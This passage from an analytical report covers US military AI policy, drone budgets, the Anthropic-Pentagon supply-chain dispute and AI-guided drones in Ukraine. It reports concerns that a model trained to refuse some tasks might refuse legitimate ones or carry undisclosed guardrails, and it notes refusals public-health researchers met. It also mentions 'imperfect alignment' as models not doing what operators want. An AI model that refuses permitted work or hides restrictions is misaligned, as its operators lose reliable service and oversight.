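Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models in use across the department within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. Officials who refuse a data request from the department's AI office have seven days to justify the refusal. Commanders whose exercises make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review.

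Many of the orders concern internal checks. Hegseth listed testing, evaluation and certification among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate, along with contracting rules, hiring rules and security approvals for software. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The directive on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's own policy, not a statute, and Hegseth made no exception for it. He told officials to approach trade-offs between risks "as if we were at war".

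Hegseth's most striking instruction is to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment. In AI research it means getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend, and if he meant that, he was accepting models that may not do what their operators want. But managers also use the word for agreement between offices, which would make the risk little more than administrative disorder. He did not estimate the risk of moving too slowly or the risk of imperfect alignment, whereas even the reckless teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model weigh an extra chance of winning against an extra chance of disaster.

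Hegseth called military AI a race five times. He used the phrase "AI arms race" once, when he told programme managers to buy systems whose components another company could replace. Outside a classified annex, he named no rival state. He wrote that innovation in America's private sector was fuelling the race, which means that much of the pressure he described comes from American companies' release schedules. In public he was blunter, saying that adversaries were running "a wartime arms race", according to Asianet Newsable.

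The Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* also claimed an American lead in deploying military AI and promised to extend it. Three months later, the Times reported that U.S. officials believed they were behind in combat drones. Both claims may be true, since the first is about AI in general and the second is about one type of aircraft. But a government that speeds up both when it is ahead and when it is behind is not simply reacting to its rival's level of arms. In Richardson's equations, its behavior looks more like the constant *g*, which represents grievance or ambition, than the reaction term *k*.

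### What the Pentagon requested and what Congress may pay

The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 included $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and supplying forces under attack. The year before, it requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) lists a further $21 billion for munitions, counter-drone technology and advanced systems such as the CCA.

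The budget of one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), would rise from $225.9 million to as much as $54.6 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) suggests that this would be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office. Much of the increase may be bookkeeping, because a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request "consolidates" all unmanned efforts, including training and maintenance. The fourfold rise from $13.4 billion is a fairer comparison, although those two categories do not match exactly either.

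According to Breaking Defense (2026), DAWG absorbed Replicator, a Biden-era initiative to acquire thousands of cheap drones, particularly for the Pacific. Concern about China has thus outlasted a change of party in the White House. But when Lieutenant General Steven Whitney defended the new request, he pointed to Ukraine's drone-on-drone combat.

Congress may not provide most of this money. The $53.6 billion depends on a separate $350 billion reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. The same bill would provide $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. By 19 November 2026, Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, was saying that a bill of that size is "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T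 Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

The regular spending bills contain far less for drones. In June the House Appropriations Committee approved $1 billion for DAWG and $1.4 billion for a counter-drone task force, and it called the reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* proposes $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an extra $3 billion for DAWG, and $11.1 billion to buy and modify crewed F-35s. The Senate bill is still a proposal, and The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* notes that the government is running on stopgap funding until 11 December.

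Senators cut the request because of how it would be funded, not because they feared China less. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* cites China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as the reason for higher spending, but objects to paying for long-term needs with one-off money. It adds that the Pentagon had committed only half of its previous reconciliation funds almost a year after Congress passed them. If the drone budget ends up at a fraction of the request, this dispute over procedure will have done more to reduce it than any Chinese restraint.

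### China, Russia and other builders

China publishes much less about its spending, but its armed forces announce contracts. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024, or about 119 a month. State-owned enterprises and research institutes with defence ties are central to this market, according to a summary by FPRI (2026), a US foreign-policy think tank. Many less traditional suppliers also win contracts, which is an aim of China's policy of civil-military fusion. The notices are good evidence that China was building steadily before the parade and before Hegseth's memorandum, but they do not show how much of this was a response to the United States.

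A Chinese supplier flew 67 drones in unison at an air show in Zhuhai as early as 2016, and showed an animated film of the drones destroying a missile launcher. US officials now say that China is developing systems that would let dozens of drones coordinate an attack without human input. That claim comes from a rival's intelligence services, which have been wrong about weapons before. Official Chinese statements are more general. Xi said in 2024 that technology would be the "main battleground" of geopolitical competition, and a Chinese embassy spokesman in Washington called for "a prudent and responsible attitude" towards military AI.

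Russia's military planners decided in 2014 that 30% of the country's combat power should be autonomous by 2025. They set this goal three years before Project Maven and more than a decade before the Beijing parade, so neither can have prompted it. In 2018 they tested an unmanned armed vehicle in Syria, where it lost its signal and missed targets. The war in Ukraine has since advanced Russia's autonomous weapons more than the plan did, because engineers can test and refine drones such as the Lancet in combat there.

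Other countries are responding to different pressures. India is investing in military AI, and so is Israel, whose forces have used it to find targets for airstrikes in Gaza. Cheap, widely available technology also lets countries such as Turkey and Pakistan develop new capabilities, and Indian planners would have reason to watch Pakistan's drones as closely as China's. France, Germany, Britain and Poland are rearming partly because they doubt the Trump administration's commitment to NATO. Models with two rivals don't account for this motive, since a state that doubts its ally can decide to arm even if its enemy has built nothing new.

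The figures for these programmes differ greatly in reliability:

| Figure | Amount | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| US request for autonomous systems, 2026 | $13.4 billion | Official request |
| US request for autonomy, drones and supply under attack, 2027 | $53.6 billion | Official request, mostly dependent on a bill in doubt |
| Senate committee's provision for drones and counter-drone systems, 2027 | $6.2 billion | Official proposal, not law |
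| Purchase of the first 150 CCAs | About $4.5 billion | Trade publisher's estimate |
| China's total for military AI | Comparable to US spending, according to some researchers | Estimate; China keeps its budgets secret |
| Russia's, India's and Israel's totals for military AI | Unknown | No reliable public total |

### Whether to call it an arms race

Heather Roff and Paul Scharre, two American scholars of autonomous weapons, are among those who object to calling the competition in AI an arms race. The objections are that AI takes up too small a share of military spending and that, as Horowitz also argues, it is a general-purpose technology.

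The spending objection still held for fiscal 2026. Bloomberg Government puts the $1.5 trillion request for 2027 at 42% above the current budget, which implies a 2026 budget of roughly $1.06 trillion. The $13.4 billion request for autonomous systems was about 1.3% of that. The $53.6 billion request for 2027 would raise the share to 3.6%, and adding the $46 billion for AI infrastructure would bring it to 6.6%. Under the Senate committee's bill, drones and counter-drone systems together would get 0.6%. All of these shares are rough because they include some remotely piloted drones and omit AI inside programmes that the budget lists under other names.

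A small share is also to be expected when the weapons are cheap. By the Senate committee's figures, five extra F-35As cost $704 million, or about $141 million each, nearly five times the estimated price of a CCA. At $30 million apiece, the 500 drones that the Air Force wants by 2032 would cost $15 billion to buy, around 1.4% of one year's Pentagon budget. The United States could therefore acquire a large new fleet of combat aircraft, and alarm its rivals, without changing the percentage much. How fast spending grows is a better test of an arms race than its share of the budget, and a fourfold rise in one year would easily meet that test if Congress funded it.

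The point about general-purpose technology applies to GenAI.mil, which gives chatbots to clerks as well as soldiers, and to the $46 billion requested for AI infrastructure, but much less to the $53.6 billion requested mainly for drones.

The evidence that the United States is responding to China is stronger than the evidence that China is responding to the United States. American officials say openly that they are planning against China. The evidence from China is parades, contract notices and a few speeches, which show a build-up but not its cause. It is fair to say that the United States is racing China in combat drones. China is probably racing back, but this has not yet been shown. It would be an overstatement to describe military AI as a whole as a race between them.

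Several programmes would probably exist without any rival. Project Maven began in response to a glut of footage, and Shanahan recalled that no military laboratory could have produced results in less than a couple of years. Once companies were selling capable chatbots, the Pentagon would have wanted them for its paperwork whatever China did. The Air Force, whose fleet is at its smallest since the Cold War, would still want cheaper aircraft, and Ohio's politicians would still want the 4,000 jobs that Anduril has promised. By contrast, Replicator's plan for thousands of expendable drones in the Pacific makes little sense without China, and the size of the planned CCA fleet would be hard to justify if nobody expected a war over Taiwan.

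Calling the competition a race can also influence policy. Peter Quaranto, writing for the Kroc Institute at the University of Notre Dame, accepts that the United States and China are racing to develop military AI but objects to the determination to win. He expects it to be very expensive and to raise the risk of future conflicts and accidents, and he would prefer governments to start with voluntary safeguards. Hegseth, by contrast, wrote that because military AI is a race, "speed wins". By that reasoning, a certification office is an obstacle even when its tests are finding faults.

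## How competition among firms weakens limits on military use

A government that wants fewer restrictions on its military AI can replace any supplier that sets a limit, as long as it has others, so it does not have to persuade them all. The supplier it replaces loses the contract, and the use that supplier objected to may go ahead with a rival's model.

Suppose eight companies could each do the job, and each has an independent 50% chance of refusing. All eight would refuse about 0.4% of the time. Even if each had a 90% chance of refusing, all eight would refuse only about 43% of the time.

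If eight companies could supply a military use, one company's refusal makes a difference only if the other seven refuse too. If each of them has an independent 50% chance of refusing, this happens once in 128 cases. A company that loses $200 million by refusing would then have to value preventing the use at $25.6 billion to break even. It may still refuse because it wants no part in the use, whatever the others do, or because it would otherwise lose staff and customers.

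Coordination changes these odds. If all eight companies follow a common rule that has an even chance of forbidding the use, they all refuse half the time. But each company would gain by selling while the others held back, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and competitors who agree not to serve a customer may break antitrust law. Legislation avoids both problems because it binds every supplier.

A company also has more power to restrict military use if its product is clearly better. Suppose the Pentagon values the best model at 100, the next best at 80, and freedom from the best model's restrictions at 10. It will accept the restrictions, because switching would lose it 20 in quality and gain it 10 in freedom. Once the second model improves to 95, the Pentagon will switch, because it would lose only 5 in quality. Leads in AI are often short, so this bargaining power may not last long.

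### From the Maven protest to looser policies

Protests by Google employees in 2018 led the company to withdraw from Project Maven, but the project continued without it. The protests also led Google to publish principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms.

The companies have since loosened their written limits. In January 2024 OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy, though it kept a ban on developing weapons. Meta's terms for its Llama models prohibited military use until November 2024, when the company made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. Days earlier, news had come out that Chinese researchers with military ties had adapted an older Llama model. Meta's terms had done little to stop them because anyone could download the model. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge on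 weapons and surveillance, and two of its executives cited the global competition for leadership in AI.

Fear of losing business to less scrupulous rivals would explain this sequence, but the sequence does not prove that companies had that fear. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had also made defence work more respectable in Silicon Valley, and a company might want the revenue even if it had no competitors.

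### How the Pentagon replaced Anthropic

The best-documented case is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which led to two lawsuits. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic and three other American AI companies, according to a brief for Congress by Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

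Judge Rita Lin recounted the next few months in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum extended that demand to every AI contract. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but insisted on keeping two, on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons, and Anthropic believed that AI made possible a kind of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

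Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had "many other vendors" that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which can shut a company out of military contracts, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

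Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defence. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

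On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had handled the negotiations, wrote a memorandum calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". The next day Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here." No contract followed, and on 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

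Anthropic sued in San Francisco and Washington on 9 March. Judge Lin suspended the February orders and one of the designations on 26 March. The appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation on 8 April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of military procurement during a war. The United States had gone to war with Iran within days of the February orders.

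Harris and Cho report that by 1 May, nine weeks after the February orders, the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems. Anthropic, which said in 2024 that it was the first to put frontier models on classified government networks, was not among them, so the Pentagon had eight alternatives to it.

### The Pentagon's case

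The Pentagon argues that the elected president and Congress, rather than Anthropic's executives, should decide how the armed forces may fight, because voters can hold them accountable. Hegseth accused the executives of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". On this view, an AI company should have no more say over how the military uses its product than a maker of artillery shells has over where they land. If every supplier set its own conditions, a system built from many companies' parts would be subject to all of them, and an officer in combat could hardly be expected to know them.

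Michael also described a practical problem in a court declaration. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. An officer under attack may have no time for such a call. A model trained to refuse some tasks might also refuse a legitimate one at a critical moment. Researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had run into refusals from Claude in 2025. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the appeals court's opinion, called the chance of models shutting down and causing operations to fail a "deeply sobering prospect" (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

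Lawfare notes that the government also feared undisclosed guardrails in Anthropic's products. A buyer cannot detect a model's restrictions by inspecting its file. Even without malice, staff who sincerely believed that a use was wrong might train a later version to avoid it. At a hearing in May, two of the three appeals judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in the vendor could be reason enough for the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

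Finally, one supplier's limits can affect other suppliers. If a contractor uses Claude to help design a missile, Anthropic's terms apply to the missile programme even though the Pentagon never bought Claude for it. Michael made this point in a television interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He claimed that Anthropic barred weapons development and battlefield management. But *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), from the conservative site RedState, lists weapons development among the uses the company had permitted.

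### The company's case

Anthropic replied that it was describing the limits of its own product. A shell behaves much the same way whoever fires it, but a language model can fail in situations its developer never tested. On this view, a ban on autonomous weapons is a safety limit rather than a veto over military decisions. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes those decisions. The argument works less well for surveillance, where Anthropic objected mainly that the use would violate fundamental rights, even if Claude did it well.

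The company also had good answers to the fear of a sudden shutdown. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and could not see what users typed. Anthropic's two limits existed only in the contract and could not be enforced by technical means. Cloud providers and the Pentagon tested each new model before approving it. The refusals at the public-health agency came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to resolve them.

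Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. RedState reports that Anthropic put press reports in the court record identifying the operation as the January capture of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. Before the February orders, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

These facts weaken the claim that Anthropic could have stopped an operation midway. They are less effective against the argument about accountability, because a private company was still trying to forbid something that the law might allow. But a government that rejects a supplier's conditions can buy from another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to make that easier. Accountability also doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from using Claude even in civilian work unrelated to their military contracts.

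### Two courts, two statutes

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, and the appeals court in Washington ruled against it on 25 September. Although the events were the same, the statutes were not:

| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| **Statute** | A 2010 provision on military procurement | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| **Source of the risk** | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
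| **Is a bad motive needed?** | Yes | No |
| **Why the Pentagon acted** | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| **Result** | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Much of the Washington case was about the meaning of "manipulate". The 2018 law covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product, add a malicious function or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that the whole phrase implied bad intent. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the reason, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law required malice, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority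 Under FASCSA* (2026).

The courts can both be right about their statutes, but they disagree about why the Pentagon acted. Lin relied on the timing, the public insults and Michael's friendly email, which together strongly suggest that Hegseth wanted to make an example of Anthropic. The appeals court attributed the Pentagon's action to a failed contract negotiation. The Pentagon may have had both motives, since Anthropic refused first and its public criticism made the refusal more embarrassing.

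Neither ruling protects a supplier's limits. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", so even if Anthropic wins every remaining appeal, the Pentagon can still drop it for refusing a contract term. The Yale Journal on Regulation notes that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement but chose a rarely used law instead. Competition among suppliers made Anthropic replaceable, but the Pentagon used state power that no ordinary buyer has when it also tried to cut the company off from other customers.

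The September ruling could add to the pressure on other companies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) raises the question of whether a logistics contractor would count as a risk if it refused to send employees to a war zone without enough protection. If so, a supplier that sets a limit would risk losing both the disputed contract and its other customers in the defence industry. The designation's practical reach remains unclear, though. In October, Steptoe noted that the Pentagon had still not posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly.

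On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could cover every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). A week later, former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those who supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

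The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

### What the refusal cost and what it prevented

Anthropic's business grew quickly during the dispute. It reported annualised revenue of $14 billion in February 2026, and the figure had passed $47 billion by May. The Pentagon contract was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.7% of the February figure. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store on 28 February, the day after Trump's order, while some ChatGPT users uninstalled it in protest at OpenAI's deal, as Harris and Cho report. Investors knew about the ban by 19 November, when, according to Adevărul's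 Romanian newspaper article *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing.

Anthropic's growth does not show that refusing cost it nothing. Lin suspended Hegseth's order to contractors, the harshest measure, after a month, and most of the growth happened while it was not in force. The company estimated that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries about the February orders, and one partner had switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. The growth may also have had little to do with the dispute, since companies were buying more AI for office work and programming anyway.

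It is also unclear whether the refusal prevented anything. There is no public evidence that a replacement model has been used to direct an autonomous weapon or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, which does not mean he planned to use it in either of these ways.

In July 2026 OpenAI published principles stating that its Pentagon contracts exclude mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Two of these exclusions sound much like the ones Anthropic wanted, so OpenAI's position complicates the idea that the Pentagon simply found a supplier without scruples.

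If OpenAI's account is accurate, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI much of what it had rejected from Anthropic. That would support Lin's view that the quarrel was partly about Anthropic's public criticism. Alternatively, OpenAI's exclusions may leave the Pentagon more room than Anthropic's. A model could, for instance, choose which areas to search without "directing" the weapon that searches them. In a leaked internal memorandum, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater", but he was criticising a rival that had just gained from Anthropic's exclusion.

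OpenAI also supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI. A company that keeps limits on military use has a commercial reason to want such a law, because it would stop competitors from winning contracts by imposing fewer limits. In a looser form of coordination, staff from OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief in Washington supporting Anthropic, even though their employers stood to gain from its exclusion.

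Anthropic's later models show how much a better product can help. Mythos, announced in April 2026, is unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic discussed possible collaboration on it with White House officials that month, and the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using it. In May Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment". On 1 December Anthropic made a newer version available to vetted cybersecurity teams across the US public sector, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Participants in an earlier trial had reported at least 129,000 verified flaws in four months, although Anthropic has not published how serious they were or how many have been fixed.

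The government was therefore willing to work with a company it had called a security threat when the company had something the government badly wanted. But finding and repairing flaws was never one of the disputed uses. Anthropic gained access to government customers through Mythos, though the Pentagon still accepted neither of the company's two exceptions.

### Investors, start-ups and Chinese suppliers

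Unlike Anthropic, many defence start-ups have no civilian business, so their investors depend on sales to governments. In June 2025 Anduril raised $2.5 billion at a valuation of $30.5 billion, and Helsing, a German company that makes drones and military software, raised €600 million. A founder who planned to refuse certain military uses would have trouble raising such sums, because each refusal shrinks the company's potential market. Limits on military use can therefore weaken even if no company changes its policy, as investment goes to firms that never set limits.

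Some investors, however, support limits on military use. Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation were among those that joined the Washington case on Anthropic's side. They are small compared with the funds behind the largest defence start-ups, and they have social as well as financial aims.

Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, said at the Vatican on 25 May 2026 that every frontier AI laboratory, including his own, works under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing" (*Pope, urging AI regulation, warns some weapons now beyond human control*, The Spokesman-Review, 2026). He was speaking at Pope Leo XIV's presentation of a document on AI, and he added that such companies need outside scrutiny. The admission is somewhat credible because it does not flatter his company, although Anthropic could also benefit from scrutiny that applied equally to its rivals.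 Olah was talking about commercial pressure in general. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the pressure to give way came from a customer, and some of the reward for refusing came from the public.

Chinese companies have less freedom to refuse their government. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work, and a company that publicly defied the armed forces could not count on independent courts to protect it. Some firms deny having military ties. When the Pentagon added Tencent, the owner of the messaging service WeChat, to its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025, Tencent called this a mistake. The list reflects a rival government's judgment, so it is weaker evidence of military ties than the Chinese military's own contract notices. Those notices show that China's armed forces, like the Pentagon, have many suppliers to choose from.

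At least one Chinese company has joined other firms in refusing to arm its robots. In October 2022 Unitree, a robot maker from Hangzhou, signed a pledge with Boston Dynamics and four other companies not to weaponise their general-purpose robots. In 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers training with a rifle-carrying robot dog that looked very much like a Unitree model. Unitree has said that it does not sell to the military, but its robots are on general sale, and buyers can mount weapons on them.

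## How current wars speed up development

In peacetime, governments can spend years testing a weapon and settling its price and limits. In war, the enemy starts looking for a weapon's weaknesses the day it is first used, and a weapon that stops working needs a replacement within weeks or months. Drones have gone through this process many times since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began in February 2022. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) counts eight phases of drone development in the first four years, or about one every six months.

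### From radio control to onboard guidance

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers by watching video from its camera. These drones appeared on the Ukrainian battlefield in 2023 in response to a shortage of artillery shells, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). Each needs one radio link for the pilot's commands and another for the video. A jammer can drown out either link with noise, and hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends, so pilots often lost control just before impact.

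In 2024 fibre-optic drones offered a way to avoid jamming, because they use a thin glass cable that unspools behind them instead of a radio signal. Russia invested heavily in them, but the price of a 50-kilometre spool has since risen from about $300 to $2,500, the Kyiv Independent reports, while an entire radio-controlled drone can cost as little as $350.

Guidance that needs no link to the pilot spread in 2025 as the next answer to jamming. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of TFL-1, a module made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. A pilot flew the drone towards a moving car and selected it as the target. Once the module had locked on, the pilot let go of the controls. The onboard computer then steered the drone to the car, using a neural network that had learned to recognise vehicles from hours of combat footage. The module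 can steer a drone this way over the last 500 metres of a flight.

CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%, and that a target now takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. These figures are roughly consistent, since a hit would take nearly seven drones on average at a 15% success rate and 1.3 at 75%, a fivefold improvement. The Fourth Law's chief executive, who has more reason than most to exaggerate, claimed only a two- to fourfold improvement, as Litnarovych reported for UNITED24 Media.

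Such drones were rare at first. According to CSIS, Ukraine bought 10,000 of them in 2024, a year in which it built nearly 2 million drones of all kinds. In September 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced that successful AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold since January, but gave no starting figure (*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*). A defence source told Janes (2026) that in three months Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets, American-developed drones with a range of over 200 kilometres, mostly with AI guidance. This matches the number of AI-guided drones of all models that Ukraine bought in 2024.

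Russian jamming had not kept pace by mid-2026, according to *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS. Soldiers have gone back to physical defences. The Atlantic Council lists shotguns, barriers, radar tripwires and acoustic sensors, and LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) discusses dummy targets that might fool the guidance software. Developers can respond by retraining their models on new footage, which restarts the cycle.

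Jamming also moves decisions from the pilot to the machine. A drone that follows a car its pilot selected is semi-autonomous in the Pentagon's terms, and the Ukrainian ministry insists that a human still decides on each strike. But an expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes an operator guiding a drone to an area, where it searches for and identifies a target by itself if the link fails. If it then attacks, it's an autonomous weapon. Engineers can build such a weapon without intending to, because each step only makes up for a lost radio signal. The same expert thinks full autonomy is premature, since an error during a 200-kilometre flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians.

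Production has grown enormously, although published estimates differ somewhat. The main ones come from Ukraine's security council, CSIS, the Australian Army Research Centre, and *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* by Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn.

| Year | Ukrainian drone production | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 5,000 drones | Australian Army Research Centre |
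| 2024 | Nearly 2 million drones | CSIS |
| 2025 | 4.5 million FPV drones | Australian Army Research Centre |
| 2025 | About 4 million robotic and autonomous systems | Horowitz and colleagues |
| 2026 | 5–6 million systems expected | Horowitz and colleagues |
| 2026 | Capacity for more than 8 million FPV drones a year | National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine |

The estimates for 2025 cannot both be right if robotic systems include FPV drones. The security council's figure is also for production capacity, not actual output. But even the lowest estimate for 2025 is 800 times the figure for 2022.

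### Data, proof and quick orders

Recognition software needs examples, and combat supplies far more of them than a test range can. Ukraine's defence minister counted 819,737 video-confirmed drone strikes in 2025, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026). A test range can provide a few tanks, but not thousands of muddy, burnt or half-hidden ones in every season, or an enemy who changes his camouflage once he starts losing vehicles. The combat record is incomplete, however, because a drone that crashes early sends back little video of the target it missed.

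Other countries want this material. In September 2026, Britain let as many as twelve British firms use Ukraine's Avengers dataset of more than six million detected objects to train models for drone swarms (Großwald, *UK Opens Ukraine's Avengers Dataset to up to Twelve British Firms*, 2026).

Combat also gives buyers evidence about a product. RBC-Ukraine, citing a report in Le Monde, describes a front-line unit that ordered TFL-1 modules after one demonstration, despite early scepticism. The state has also begun to run its own trials. In September 2026, seven companies each had up to three attempts to hit a moving armoured vehicle with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six scored the required two hits, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

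A module that hits 75% of the time would pass this trial 84% of the time, so six passes out of seven is roughly consistent with CSIS's figures. But a module that hits only half the time would still pass half the time. The trial is fast because it's small, and front-line units will discover which of the six products that passed are weaker.

Companies that pass can reach customers quickly. LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026) reports that more than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI drones, and that a state marketplace offers soldiers 46 AI products. Estimates of the time from idea to use vary. Phachulia (2026) writes in *Innovation Under Fire* that development cycles have shrunk from years to weeks or even days. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* reports that an interceptor drone that automated 95% of an attack on a Russian Shahed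 took just under a year to get from prototype to combat. The shorter times probably refer to changes in software or parts, and the longer ones to new aircraft.

The Pentagon's effort to buy cheap drones in bulk shows how much slower purchasing is in peacetime than in war. Horowitz and colleagues report that by mid-2026 it had ordered 22,320 drones and manufacturers had shipped fewer than 3,000. Ukraine used more than 200,000 a month in 2025, by the Australian Army Research Centre's count, and at that rate would use up the Pentagon's order in three or four days.

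### Which armies are learning

Ukraine's partners learn by training with its soldiers and buying weapons that have worked there. In NATO's 2025 Hedgehog exercise, Ukrainian drone operators played the enemy and simulated destroying 17 armoured vehicles, which put two battalions out of action in a day, according to RSIS. In July 2026 a Hornet flew in a demonstration during a US Marine exercise in California.

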